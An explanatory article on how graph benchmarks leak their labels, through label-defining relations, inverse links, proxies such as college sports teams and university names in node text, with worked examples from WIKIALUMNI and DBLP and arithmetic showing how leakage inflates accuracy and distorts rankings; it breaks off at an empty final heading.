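# Removing nodes that reveal the label from graph benchmarks

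## What graph benchmarks test and how the answer gets into the input

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the links are the references between them. A knowledge graph stores facts, each written as a triple (head node, relation, tail node). For example, (Ana, alumniOf, Yale) records that Ana studied at Yale. Search and question-answering systems use large public knowledge graphs such as Wikidata and YAGO. Even the largest have gaps, as Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues note in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2017), and researchers train models to fill them.

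The designer of a graph benchmark hides some facts and counts how often a model predicts them correctly. In node classification, the model predicts a node's label from its features and its place in the graph, such as which university Ana attended. In link prediction, the model predicts which links are missing, such as whether the triple (Ana, worksFor, Elm Hospital) belongs in the graph. Abboud and Ceylan (2021), in *Node Classification Meets Link Prediction on Knowledge Graphs*, turn labels into links for some of their models by adding a node for each class and a relation that points to it. More often, a designer turns a relation in a knowledge graph into a column of labels. If the designer then leaves in the original links, or other links that state the same fact, the model can look up the answer.

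### Reading the label off a small graph

Seven nodes are enough to show this. There are two people, Ana and Ben; two universities, Yale and Duke; the Yale Rowing Club; the city of New Haven; and an invented employer, Elm Hospital. The links are:

- (Ana, alumniOf, Yale) and (Yale, hasAlumnus, Ana)
- (Ben, alumniOf, Duke) and (Duke, hasAlumnus, Ben)
- (Ana, memberOf, Yale Rowing Club)
- (Ana, worksFor, Elm Hospital) and (Ben, worksFor, Elm Hospital)
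- (Yale, locatedIn, New Haven) and (Elm Hospital, locatedIn, New Haven)

The task is to predict each person's university. The designer made the labels from alumniOf, so alumniOf is the label-defining relation. Ben's label, Duke, is used for training, while Ana's label, Yale, stays hidden for the test.

The usual models for this task are graph neural networks. They represent each node as a vector (a list of numbers) and update that vector by combining it with the vectors of the node's neighbours. One round of updates is a message-passing step. In the version that Schlichtkrull and colleagues built for knowledge graphs, the step is

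$$h'_i = \sigma\Big( W_0 h_i + \sum_{r} \frac{1}{c_{i,r}} \sum_{j \in N_r(i)} W_r h_j \Big)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are the vectors of node $i$ before and after the step, and $N_r(i)$ is the set of its neighbours under relation $r$. Each relation has its own matrix of learned weights, $W_r$, and another learned matrix, $W_0$, multiplies the node's own previous vector. The constant $c_{i,r}$ is typically the number of neighbours under that relation, which turns the sum into an average. The function $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

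What matters for leakage is the vector that each node starts with. When nodes have no features of their own, Schlichtkrull and colleagues give each one a "one-hot" vector, which has a 1 in a position that belongs to that node alone and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column of the matrix. So after a single step Ana's vector is

$$h'_{\text{Ana}} = \sigma\big( W_{\text{alumniOf}}[\text{Yale}] + W_{\text{hasAlumnus}}[\text{Yale}] + W_{\text{memberOf}}[\text{Club}] + W_{\text{worksFor}}[\text{Hospital}] + W_0[\text{Ana}] \big)$$

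where the square brackets mean "the column for". The first term depends on which university Ana attended and on nothing else. One step has carried the identity of Yale to Ana.

Suppose the model has only this one layer and two outputs, a score for Yale and a score for Duke, and that training has set the alumniOf column for Yale to (5, 0), the alumniOf column for Duke to (0, 5) and all other weights to zero. Ana's scores are (5, 0). The softmax, the standard way of turning scores into probabilities, gives Yale $e^5/(e^5+1)$, or 99.3%. The model classifies Ben as a Duke graduate with the same confidence. Its weights amount to a lookup table with one row per university, so it has inferred nothing about Ana or Ben.

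(Training on seven nodes could not actually produce the Yale column, because Ana is the only Yale graduate and her label is hidden. A real benchmark has many graduates of each university, all linked to the same university node and so all sharing one column. The graduates with visible labels fix the column, and it then works for the graduates in the test.)

After the alumniOf links are deleted, the input still contains the link (Yale, hasAlumnus, Ana). hasAlumnus is an inverse relation, which states the same fact from the other end. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also add a reversed copy of every relation, so messages travel both ways along each link. After retraining, the model can use the hasAlumnus columns to reach 99.3% again. Yale is a label-adjacent node, one whose link to the target node states or directly implies the label. Even if both relations are removed, the rowing club can still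 reveal the label. If nearly all the club members in the training data went to Yale, training will shift the club's column towards Yale, and a column of (2, 0) is enough for 88%. The club is a proxy, which nearly determines the label without stating it.

The same is true if the nodes carry text descriptions instead of one-hot vectors. The vector for Yale still differs from the vector for Duke, and one step still passes it to neighboring nodes.

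### Hidden labels on visible nodes

Graph benchmarks often use a transductive setting, which Abboud and Ceylan describe as a single fixed graph in which the model has access to every node during training and only some of the labels are missing. A test node's links are therefore in the input during training, whereas most machine learning withholds test examples until training is over. (In the inductive setting, new nodes can appear at test time.) The training error counts only labelled nodes, so Ana contributes nothing to it, but messages still pass along her links throughout training.

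Hiding a label here means blanking one cell in a column stored separately from the graph. The triple that the designer used to fill that cell remains in the graph.

Transductive evaluation is not itself a flaw. Someone completing Wikidata has all of it, including the incomplete entries, so a test that shows the model those entries is realistic. Switching to the inductive setting would not fix the problem either, because if a new person is added with an alumniOf link, that link still reveals the answer.

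### Why the answer is so often in the graph

Labelling thousands of people by hand is expensive, so most designers take labels from a relation that already records the answer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested node classification on four benchmarks labelled this way, and in each case they first removed the relations that supplied the labels. They removed isMutagenic from MUTAG, a set of molecules, and hasLithogenesis from BGS, a set of rock types. AIFB needed two removals, employs and affiliation, which, judging by their names, seem to record one fact in opposite directions, much like alumniOf and hasAlumnus. Abboud and Ceylan built their alumni benchmark from alumniOf and excluded every node at the tail end of that relation.

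Sometimes the label is calculated from many links instead of copied from one, which makes the overlap easier to miss. Wang, Qu and colleagues audited four datasets from the Temporal Graph Benchmark, a widely used suite for graphs that change over time, in *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026). One dataset records yearly agricultural trade between nations, and the model has to predict how a nation's trade in a given year will divide among its partners. The label is each partner's share, computed from that year's links. The benchmark's evaluation code gave the model all of those links before it had to make the prediction. A counter with no learned parameters scored perfectly just by adding up the links and dividing by the total.

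The same thing happens in ordinary tables of data, where it is easier to see what the model fails to learn. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, studied a hospital score for liver function that doctors define by thresholds on a single blood measurement, bilirubin. A simple statistical model given four other blood measurements explained 26% of the variation in the score. With bilirubin added, it explained 100%, and the other four contributed nothing. They then trained a neural network on all 43 available measurements, and it reached 97% accuracy on test data. When they withheld bilirubin at test time, the network predicted a score of zero in 99.7% of cases and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, roughly what it would get by always predicting zero. The other measurements held some information about the liver, but the network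 could predict the score without them because its input included the measurement that defines the score.

A fact in a linked database also tends to be stored in several places. In a 2008 contest on predicting hospital-acquired pneumonia, which Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) describe in *Medical Data Mining*, the diagnosis to be predicted could appear in three of the four linked tables. The organisers removed it from all three, but the removal left traces. A missing diagnosis code, combined with one other field, marked many hospital records as certain positives and others as certain negatives. Rosset and colleagues won with a score of 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They estimated that the traces alone would give a score of 0.84, slightly above the runner-up's 0.83.

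### Leakage, shortcuts and legitimate evidence

Some links help a model without leaking the answer. If Ana works in New Haven, she is somewhat more likely to have studied there, and a good model should use that evidence. A benchmark designer needs a rule for telling such evidence from the answer itself.

The standard definition of leakage comes from Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, who call it the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Whether information is legitimate depends mostly on whether the model would have it when it has to predict, and *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) restates the definition in those terms. In an earlier example from Rosset and colleagues, a model may discover that people who miss many days of work are likely to be sick, which is true but useless because the days off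 follow from the illness. They also point out that evidence need not be causal to be legitimate, as long as it is available when needed.

If every record has a date, leakage can be checked mechanically. Wang and colleagues give each label a query time, when the model must predict it, and an availability time, by which everything the label summarises has happened. An evaluation is free of leakage if, at each query time, the model has received no links from that time or later and no past labels whose availability time is later than the query time. The trade dataset fails this test because the model receives links from the query time or later.

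A triple like (Ana, alumniOf, Yale) usually has no date, so the designer has to apply the test by imagining a use, such as filling in missing universities in a knowledge graph. For a person like Ana, the links then sort roughly as follows.

| Link | Present when her university is missing? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (Ana, alumniOf, Yale) | No, this is the missing fact | Leakage |
| (Yale, hasAlumnus, Ana) | Rarely, if the database derives one relation from the other | Leakage |
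| (Ana, memberOf, Yale Rowing Club) | Often | Available, but a likely shortcut |
| (Ana, worksFor, Elm Hospital) and the hospital's link to New Haven | Often | Legitimate evidence |

The club passes the availability test but may still be a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns the positions and ignores the shapes, so it does well on new pictures with the same arrangement but does no better than guessing when the arrangement changes.

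Leakage is a fault in what the model receives, whereas a shortcut is a rule the model has learned. Either can occur without the other. Wang and colleagues report that TGN, a graph neural network with a memory for past events, gained little from the leaked trade links that gave the simple counter a perfect score. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them uses something that is in the photograph at prediction time, so nothing has leaked, but the network fails when the cow is on a beach. Whether the rowing club is a problem depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. "Club members went to Yale" is a good rule if the aim is to fill gaps by any means, but a high score that rests on club names is misleading if the aim is to show that a model can combine weak evidence from many links.

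An ordinary held-out test set exposes neither leakage nor shortcuts. Claudia Perlich, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, says in the Data Skeptic interview *Predictive Models on Random Data* that the test set has the same defect as the training set because both come from the same prepared data. Geirhos and colleagues say that a test set drawn in the same way as the training data cannot show whether a model has learned a rule about position or a rule about shape.

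The availability test has limits. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) discusses a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The model would not have that information for a new patient, so it is leakage. But if a clinic did have it, the prediction would be trivial. The hasAlumnus row in the table has the same problem. Some knowledge graphs may well list Ana among Yale's alumni while her own entry lacks a university, and in that case a database query is the right way to find her university and a learned model is unnecessary.

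Whether a feature is legitimate can also depend on how the model will be used, even when the data stay the same. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) notes that a dataset can be spurious for one task and valid for another, and that the background of a photograph is relevant evidence when the task is to tell day from night. Perlich gives the example of a breast cancer contest in which patients' identification numbers predicted cancer because the organisers had pooled patients from several sites, including a screening centre with few cancers and a treatment centre with many. A model that has learned to recognise the site is useful if a hospital will use it at those same sites, but anywhere else, she says, "all bets are off". Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide this kind of leakage into subtypes, because judging whether a feature is legitimate requires domain knowledge and the answer varies from problem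 to problem. They ask researchers to justify the features they use.

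## How the alumni-of benchmark was built

Abboud and Ceylan built WIKIALUMNI, a benchmark in which a model has to predict which of 24 universities a person attended. They deleted every university from the graph but left in sports teams and Wikipedia text that point almost directly to the right one. The best models they tried got about 42% of people right, compared with 4% for guessing. Because those clues remained, it is unclear how much of that accuracy comes from inference.

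### From a million alumni facts to 16,800 people

The facts come from YAGO 4. Pellissier-Tanon, Weikum and Suchanek (2020) describe in *YAGO 4* how they took facts from Wikidata, which volunteers edit, and translated them into 116 relations from schema.org, a standard vocabulary for describing things on web pages. They then removed facts that broke rules such as "a person has at most one birthplace". Suchanek, Alam and colleagues, in *Design Decisions for the YAGO schema*, count 1,010,857 alumniOf facts in the result. Abboud and Ceylan used a smaller edition, which covers only the roughly 5 million entities that have an English Wikipedia article.

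The benchmark includes only people with exactly one alma mater in YAGO, so that each person has a single right answer. Someone with a first degree from Michigan and a doctorate from Chicago is excluded if YAGO lists both universities, but included if it lists only one. Wikidata editors can also mark one of several statements as preferred, and when they did, Pellissier-Tanon and colleagues kept only the preferred one. So some people in the benchmark probably attended a second university that is missing from the data, and any clues about it will point to the wrong label.

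A university could become a class if it was in North America and appeared at the tail of alumniOf at least 700 times. By restricting the classes to North America, Abboud and Ceylan made nationality a weaker proxy for the university without deleting any nationality links. Someone who studied at the University of Tokyo, for example, is very probably Japanese, so a nationality link would nearly reveal the class. The restriction works less well for the University of Toronto, the only one of the 24 universities outside the United States, since Canadian nationality is presumably a strong hint. But Toronto graduates are 1 in 24 of the people, so even a model that got all of them right from nationality alone would gain only about 4 points of accuracy.

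For each of 24 universities, the benchmark includes the 700 people with the most links in YAGO 4, for a total of 16,800 people. Because the classes are the same size, always guessing the same university scores 1/24, or 4.2%. Choosing the best-connected people also gives the models more information about each person than they would have for someone with only two or three links.

Next they added every node that shares a link with one of the 16,800, except plain values, such as codes and coordinates, and any node that appears as the tail of alumniOf, even if it is not one of the 24 classes. They then dropped all relations with fewer than 10 links. This left 52,714 nodes and 121,857 links.

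Each node also needed a text feature. Abboud and Ceylan took the introduction of its Wikipedia article (or, for about 0.2% of nodes, a Wikidata summary) and averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in it. GloVe is a published table that gives each word 300 numbers, with similar numbers for words that occur in similar contexts. Dropping the 36 nodes without usable text produced the final graph:

| Part of WIKIALUMNI | Count |
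|---|---|
| Nodes | 52,678 |
| Links | 121,836 |
| Relations | 29 |
| Classes | 24 |
| People with training labels | 10,080 |
| People with validation labels | 5,040 |
| People with test labels | 1,680 |

The graph is shallow because all 29 relations are of a kind that can have a person at one end, such as birthPlace, spouse or actor. It has no relation linking a town to its state, although YAGO 4 has millions of such facts. The graph therefore gives a model little information beyond people and the things one step away from them.

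If we ignore the size thresholds, the procedure would remove Yale and Duke from the seven-node graph in the previous section because they are tails of alumniOf. It would also remove Ben because Duke is not one of the 24 classes, and New Haven because it has no direct link to Ana. Ana, Elm Hospital and the Yale Rowing Club would remain.

### Why the universities go and not only the links

With the universities and their alumniOf links still in the graph, the task would be trivial. Write $G$ for the graph and $y_p$ for the label of person $p$. The labels come from the rule

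$$y_p = u \quad \text{exactly when} \quad (p, \text{alumniOf}, u) \in G$$

and each person has only one such $u$. A program that follows the person's alumniOf link and prints the name at the other end is therefore right for all 16,800 people. It scores 100% by construction and needs no training. A graph neural network would have to learn this rule, but with an average of 420 training graduates per university it would have plenty of examples.

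Deleting the alumniOf links alone would stop the lookup program. Abboud and Ceylan deleted the nodes as well, so that a model could not succeed by "simply identifying the relevant institution neighbor". A person can have several links to the same university. If a Yale graduate goes back to teach there, the graph may also contain (person, affiliation, Yale) or (person, worksFor, Yale). Either link is a usable clue if enough Yale teachers in the training data are also Yale graduates. Deleting the node removes all of these links, including any the designer has not thought of.

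The extra protection may have been modest in this graph. Suchanek and colleagues' list of YAGO 4 relations has no inverse of alumniOf, such as hasAlumnus. It shows only 1,535 worksFor facts and 13,933 affiliation facts for all of YAGO 4, so most academics have no link to their employer through either relation. But memberOf has nearly 2 million facts, and some of those may lead to universities. Abboud and Ceylan do not say how many links other than alumniOf the deletion removed.

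The deletion of universities that are not classes is harder to explain, because none of the 16,800 people has an alumniOf link to one. Abboud and Ceylan give no separate reason for it, but the most likely one is that parts of universities can have their own entries in Wikidata. Many people's alumniOf links lead to Harvard Law School, for example, and not to Harvard University. The law school is not one of the 24 classes, but a link to it from a Harvard graduate, such as an employer link, would reveal the label nearly as much as a link to Harvard itself. Deleting everything that is ever the tail of alumniOf removes such schools without a hand-made list of which school belongs to which university.

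The rule is broad enough to remove some fair evidence too. Someone who teaches at a small college in Ohio is perhaps a little more likely to have studied at Ohio State, and a model can no longer use that clue.

Abboud and Ceylan report no run with the universities still in the graph, either in their main experiments or in the appendices, so the published results don't show how much the deletion lowered scores. The 57.6-point gap between the lookup program's 100% and the best score, 42.4%, doesn't measure this effect, because it compares a hand-written rule on one graph with a trained network on another. Measuring it would require training the same network on each graph.

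### Scores without the universities

Abboud and Ceylan tested several kinds of model on the finished graph. They repeated the tests after dropping 10% and then 20% of the links, chosen so that no node lost its last link. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | What it uses | All links | 10% dropped | 20% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Nothing | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Label propagation | Links | 32.2 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
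| TransE | Links | 34.0 | 32.2 | 29.8 |
| Plain neural network | The person's own text | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| rGCN | Links and text | 42.4 | 39.7 | 39.0 |
| GAT | Links and text | 42.4 | 41.2 | 40.0 |
| MLP-BoxE | Links and text | 42.1 | 41.4 | 40.5 |

Label propagation is the simplest method here that uses the graph. It starts from the people whose university is known and repeatedly spreads their labels along the links, ignoring text and relation types. If most of the known members of a club went to Yale, the remaining members get the label Yale. TransE is a link-prediction model that learns a position for every node. rGCN is the graph neural network whose update step is in the previous section, and GAT is a graph neural network that learns how much weight to put on each neighbour. MLP-BoxE, which Abboud and Ceylan built, learns to predict missing links and labels together.

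These are all validation scores, and each is the best accuracy reached during training, averaged over five runs. Abboud and Ceylan also used validation accuracy to choose settings, so the scores are probably a little high. They give no scores for the 1,680 test people. The bias is unlikely to change the overall pattern. Models using only links or only text each classify about a third of people correctly, and models using both classify about 42% correctly. Since using both works better than using either alone, links and text must help with partly different people.

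Abboud and Ceylan dropped links to imitate the gaps in real knowledge graphs. When they drop a fifth of the links, rGCN loses 3.4 points and MLP-BoxE loses only 1.6, which puts MLP-BoxE ahead of both graph neural networks. They attribute this to MLP-BoxE's ability to fill in some of the missing links.

The same runs are less informative about leakage. Label propagation beats guessing by 28.0 points with all the links in place and by 23.8 points with a fifth of them removed, so it loses 15% of its advantage. If every correct answer depended on a single link, the loss would be about a fifth. It is therefore quite possible that many of the correct answers do depend on one link, but random dropping cannot show whether that link is ordinary evidence or a near giveaway, because it removes both at the same rate.

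In a further experiment, they replaced the averaged word vectors with a less informative list of which of the 100 most frequent words appear in each introduction. The plain neural network fell from 35.5% to 19.0%, rGCN to 33.1% and GAT to 30.9%. The link-prediction models held up better, at 34% to 35%. The original text features evidently contributed a lot to the scores, which matters because the deletion step did not change them.

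### Team memberships

Abboud and Ceylan write that "no relation gives away a specific alma mater". This is true of the relation types, since knowing that a person has some memberOf link does not tell you where they studied. But a model's input also includes the node at the other end of the link, and a university's own sports team is a much stronger clue to where someone studied than a political party is.

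WIKIALUMNI has 12,337 memberOf links, about a tenth of all its links. Suchanek and colleagues treat Wikidata's "member of sports team" as a kind of memberOf, so athletes' teams are a likely source of these links. Some will be college teams and others professional clubs, but Abboud and Ceylan publish only the total number of memberOf links, not a count for each kind. They also report no run with memberOf removed, which would have given a rough upper limit on how much the models gain from teams.

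They do examine one team link in detail, though for a different purpose. Edmund Dollard coached basketball at Syracuse University from 1911 to 1924. In the full graph he has three neighbours: the United States (nationality), basketball coach (hasOccupation) and Syracuse Orange (memberOf), the name of the university's sports teams. In the version with 20% of links dropped, only the United States is left. Most people in the graph are presumably American too, so a model that relies on existing links has almost no useful information about him.

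MLP-BoxE nevertheless labelled him a Syracuse graduate. It scores each possible fact by a kind of distance, so a lower score means more confidence. The missing link to Syracuse Orange scored 3.99, lower than the 4.33 for his nationality link, which was in the training data. The missing link to his occupation scored 5.19. Abboud and Ceylan present this as a success for link prediction, since the model recovered the missing links and those links made the label much easier to predict.

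The label is correct. According to the Greater Syracuse Sports Hall of Fame's *Edmund Dollard*, he graduated from Syracuse in 1908 and captained the basketball team in his senior year. A player's link to a college team is strong evidence for the label, because college teams draw their players from their own students. A coach's link is weaker evidence. Roy Danforth coached Syracuse from 1968 to 1976 but had played his college basketball at Southern Mississippi. Syracuse Orange is therefore a proxy, like the rowing club in the small example, and it can still be used to predict the label after Syracuse University is deleted, because the labels of the team's other members remain.

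### University names in the text

The current introduction to Dollard's English Wikipedia article names Syracuse University in its second sentence as the place where he coached. The introduction to the Syracuse Orange article describes the Orange as the teams that represent Syracuse University. So the name of the deleted node may well have survived in both Dollard's text and his neighbour's, which a graph neural network combines. Abboud and Ceylan do not describe removing university names from the introductions.

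This changes how one should read the Dollard example. MLP-BoxE represents each node $i$ mainly by the vector

$$e'_i = \lambda e_i + f(x_i)$$

where $e_i$ is a position learned from the node's links and labels, $x_i$ is its text vector, $f$ is a small neural network and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight, which worked best at 0.5. With only the United States left as a neighbour, Dollard's links can say very little about Syracuse. Nearly everything the model knows about him must come from $f(x_i)$. If his introduction already named the university in 2021, the model may have read "Syracuse" in the text, predicted the team from it and predicted the label from it too. That would be much less impressive than inferring a missing membership from the structure of the graph.

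It is unknown how many of the 16,800 people have introductions that name their school. The text-only score of 35.5% does not measure this share. Each introduction's vector is an average over its words, so a single mention of "Syracuse" in 100 words contributes one hundredth of the vector, and the model may miss it. The model may also answer correctly from legitimate evidence, such as a naval career that suggests the Naval Academy.

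The experiment with the 100 most frequent words does not show whether university names mattered either. Few university names can be common enough to make that list, so the drop to 19.0% is as expected if they did. But the list also lacks most of the words for places, professions and employers, and their absence could explain the drop too. Abboud and Ceylan did not try deleting only the university names from the introductions and training again, which would separate these explanations.

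### Facts stored twice

WIKIALUMNI also serves as a link-prediction benchmark, where the task is to predict the dropped links. Most of its parent-child facts are probably in the graph twice, once as a children link and once as a parent link. There are 2,028 children links and 2,021 parent links, and Suchanek and colleagues later removed parent from YAGO because it was redundant with children. Abboud and Ceylan, however, say that none of the benchmark's relations trivially map to one another, and give inverse relations as an example of what they avoided.

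When a children link is among the dropped 20%, the matching parent link usually remains in the training data, and a model can infer the missing link from it. Parent and children links make up only 3.3% of all links, so this leak should have little effect on the average score. It does not affect predictions of universities, for which a family link is ordinary evidence.

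## Why a readable answer inflates accuracy, and by how much

When the graph contains the answer for most training examples, a model usually learns to read it from the graph. Its score then depends largely on how many test items also have a readable answer. How much this inflates the score varies a lot. When Wang and colleagues repaired three leaky datasets and reran the same methods, those that relied entirely on the leaked input lost between 3% and 17% of their score, and the ranking of the methods changed.

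### Why training settles on the lookup

Training changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce a loss. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. In each step, a training example's effect on the weights is proportional to $1-q$, so an example the model already gets right with confidence has almost no effect.

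Suppose the small graph from the first section had 100 graduates of Duke and 100 of Yale, and that Elm Hospital employed 60 of the Duke graduates and 40 of the Yale graduates. At the start $q$ is 0.5 for everyone, so each graduate pushes with strength 0.5. All 100 Duke graduates push the alumniOf column for Duke towards Duke, for a total of 50. The hospital's column gets 60 pushes towards Duke and 40 towards Yale, for a net total of 10. The lookup therefore grows five times as fast as the employer evidence. Once the lookup gives everyone the right label with 99.3% probability, each push has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.007 and the hospital's total is about 0.1. The employer is still evidence of the label, but almost no error is left for it to reduce.

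*Gradient Starvation* (2020) names this effect and demonstrates it on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly, a straight line could separate the classes, though only with a very thin margin, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not make it use the vertical coordinate. The accompanying proof covers only a simplified network with two features.

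A more recent proof, in LaBonte and Muthukumar's *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), covers an ordinary two-layer network on a task where the real rule is harder to learn than the shortcut. Each example is a list of many values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values are equal, so neither value predicts it alone. The third value agrees with the label in all but a small fraction of examples. The network learns the third value first, and the stronger that feature becomes, the more it holds back learning of the real rule. After training on enough data to have learned the rule without the shortcut, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third value agrees with the label and 0% on those where it disagrees. The proof requires the disagreements to become very rare as the examples get longer. When the share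 of disagreements is fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule as well. A label-defining link never disagrees with the label, so it is a more extreme case than the one they prove.

One might hope that a larger dataset would solve the problem. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a useful way to see when it would. They treat learning as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost

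$$L + N \cdot D$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples and $D$ is the average number of bits per example that the rule wastes compared with the best possible prediction. A complex rule replaces a simple one when

$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}$$

As an invented example, if the complex rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per person, it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 20,000 people. More data can therefore lead the learner to abandon an imperfect proxy such as the rowing club. But a lookup that is always right needs no extra bits per person, so $D_{\text{simple}}$ is zero and the complex rule's total description stays longer however much data there is. Real networks only approximate this ideal learner, although Marty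 and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured handwritten digits switched between rules much as the theory predicts.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (2023) shows that standard training can rely on an imperfect shortcut even when another feature determines the label perfectly. A leaked answer is both simple and perfect, so training is even less likely to favor another feature over it.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Enhanced Graph Neural Network for Semi-supervised Node Classification*, tested this on a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers in 40 subject areas. They added a node for each subject area and, in one experiment, linked every training paper, but no test papers, to the node for its own label. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 96.1% on the training papers but fell from 72.9% to 67.5% on the test papers, because the network had learned to rely on a link that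 the test papers lacked. Yu and colleagues fixed this by randomly splitting the training papers in each round, linking some to their labels and having the model predict the labels of the others. The model then never saw the label link for a paper it was being graded on, and test accuracy rose to 73.4%.

In a leaky benchmark the test items have the link too, so the same learned rule raises the test score.

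### The arithmetic of an inflated score

Let $p$ be the share of test items with a readable answer, $s$ the model's accuracy on those items and $r$ its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

$$A = p\,s + (1-p)\,r$$

As an illustration, take $p = 0.6$, $s = 0.99$ and $r = 0.42$. The last number is close to the best score on WIKIALUMNI, and the other two are invented. Then

$$A = 0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.42 = 0.594 + 0.168 = 0.762$$

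Suppose a model can infer the correct answer 42% of the time, but 60% of the answers can be read from the graph, and the model gets 99% of those right. Its measured accuracy is then 76.2%, which is inflated by 34.2 points. In general, the inflation is $A - r = p(s-r)$, where $A$ is the measured accuracy, $r$ is the accuracy when the model has to infer the answer, $p$ is the share of answers that are readable, and $s$ is the accuracy on those answers. The inflation is largest when many answers are readable and answers are hard to infer. If the model could already infer 90% of the answers, the same leak would add only 5.4 points.

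The leak also hides differences between models. For two models, 1 and 2, the gap in overall accuracy is

$$A_1 - A_2 = p\,(s_1 - s_2) + (1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$$

If both models read the leaked answers equally well, the first term is zero and the measured gap is the real gap multiplied by $1-p$. The table shows this for a second invented model that infers 34% of answers, 8 percentage points fewer than the first.

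| Share of readable answers | Better model | Weaker model | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.0% | 34.0% | 8.0 points |
| 20% | 53.4% | 47.0% | 6.4 points |
| 60% | 76.2% | 73.0% | 3.2 points |
| 100% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0 |

With 60% of the answers readable, only the other 40% of the test set is really comparing the two models.

The weaker model can score higher if it reads leaked answers more accurately. Suppose the better model reads 90% of them correctly and the weaker one still reads 99%. Their scores become 70.8% and 73.0%, so the leaderboard ranks them in the wrong order. With these values of $p$ and $r$, a reading advantage of a little over 5 points cancels an 8-point disadvantage in inference.

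An $r$ calculated from a published score describes a model trained on the leaky graph, and that model may have learned less than it would have on a clean one. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on papers without a readable label fell by 5.4 points because the training papers had one. A valid score therefore requires retraining on the repaired graph, not just testing the old model on the unreadable items. The same arithmetic applies to link prediction, where an inverse relation can make a test link readable, as in the FB15k benchmark.

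### Venues and research fields in DBLP

*An Attention-based Graph Neural Network for Heterogeneous Structural Learning* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) reports a comparison on a graph built from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The graph has 14,376 papers, 14,475 authors and 20 venues (conferences or journals). The task is to classify each paper as databases, data mining, machine learning or information retrieval. Hong and colleagues labeled each paper with its venue's field and left the venue nodes in the graph, so every answer is readable.

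There are as many links between papers and venues as there are papers, so presumably each paper has exactly one, which makes $p$ equal to 1. A table with 20 rows, one for each venue, would classify every paper correctly. A model could almost certainly learn every row in training, since 80% of the papers have visible labels, or about 575 per venue.

Hong and colleagues also built a graph without venues from AMiner, another publication database. They say leaving out the venues makes the task harder. The table gives micro F1 scores for papers in both graphs, averaged over ten runs. Micro F1 equals accuracy when each item has one label.

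| Model | DBLP papers, venues present | AMiner papers, venues absent |
|---|---|---|
| HAN | 100.0 | 91.5 |
| HERec | 99.9 | 78.8 |
| HetSANN | 99.7 | 91.2 |
| DeepWalk | 99.4 | 87.7 |
| GCN | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GAT | 89.1 | 90.8 |
| R-GCN | 81.9 | 90.8 |
| metapath2vec | 70.4 | 71.9 |

HAN is a graph neural network that uses meta-paths, which are hand-picked patterns of node types. One pattern here was paper–venue–paper, which makes any two papers from the same venue neighbours. All of a paper's neighbours under this pattern have its label. Hong and colleagues attribute HAN's perfect score to the venue nodes and this pattern.

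DeepWalk is almost as accurate without using the papers' text. It takes random walks through the graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that occur near each other on the walks. Each venue connects about 700 papers, so papers from the same venue probably end up with similar vectors, and a small classifier can then separate them by field.

R-GCN, the relational network whose update step appears in the first section, gets only 81.9% even though the venue is one step away, so having the answer within reach does not guarantee that a network will use it well. One possible reason is each venue's starting vector. Hong and colleagues say that, in their own model, nodes without features can start with either a one-hot vector or a vector of zeros. If the venues started with zeros in R-GCN too, a single step would carry nothing that distinguishes one venue from another, and the model would have to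 recover the venue's identity from its other papers. The three layers may also have mixed the venue's signal with too much other information.

Because $p$ is 1, the ranking on DBLP mostly reflects how well each model exploits the venue. DeepWalk beats R-GCN by 17.5 points on DBLP but trails it by 3.1 on AMiner. From DBLP to AMiner, HERec drops from second place to seventh and R-GCN rises from seventh to third. HAN leads R-GCN by 18.1 points on DBLP and by 0.6 on AMiner. Here the leak widened the gaps between models, whereas it narrows them when all models exploit it equally well.

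These are two different datasets, though, so the difference between the columns does not measure the effect of the venues. The AMiner graph has 20,201 papers in four fields, two of which, computer vision and natural language processing, are not in the DBLP task and may be easier to tell apart. Unlike the DBLP graph, it also has 44,551 citation links between papers and 31,224 collaboration links between authors. R-GCN may have done better on AMiner because of the citations. A controlled comparison would delete the 20 venue nodes from the DBLP graph and retrain all eight models, but Hong and colleagues do not report one.

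### When the answer is two steps away

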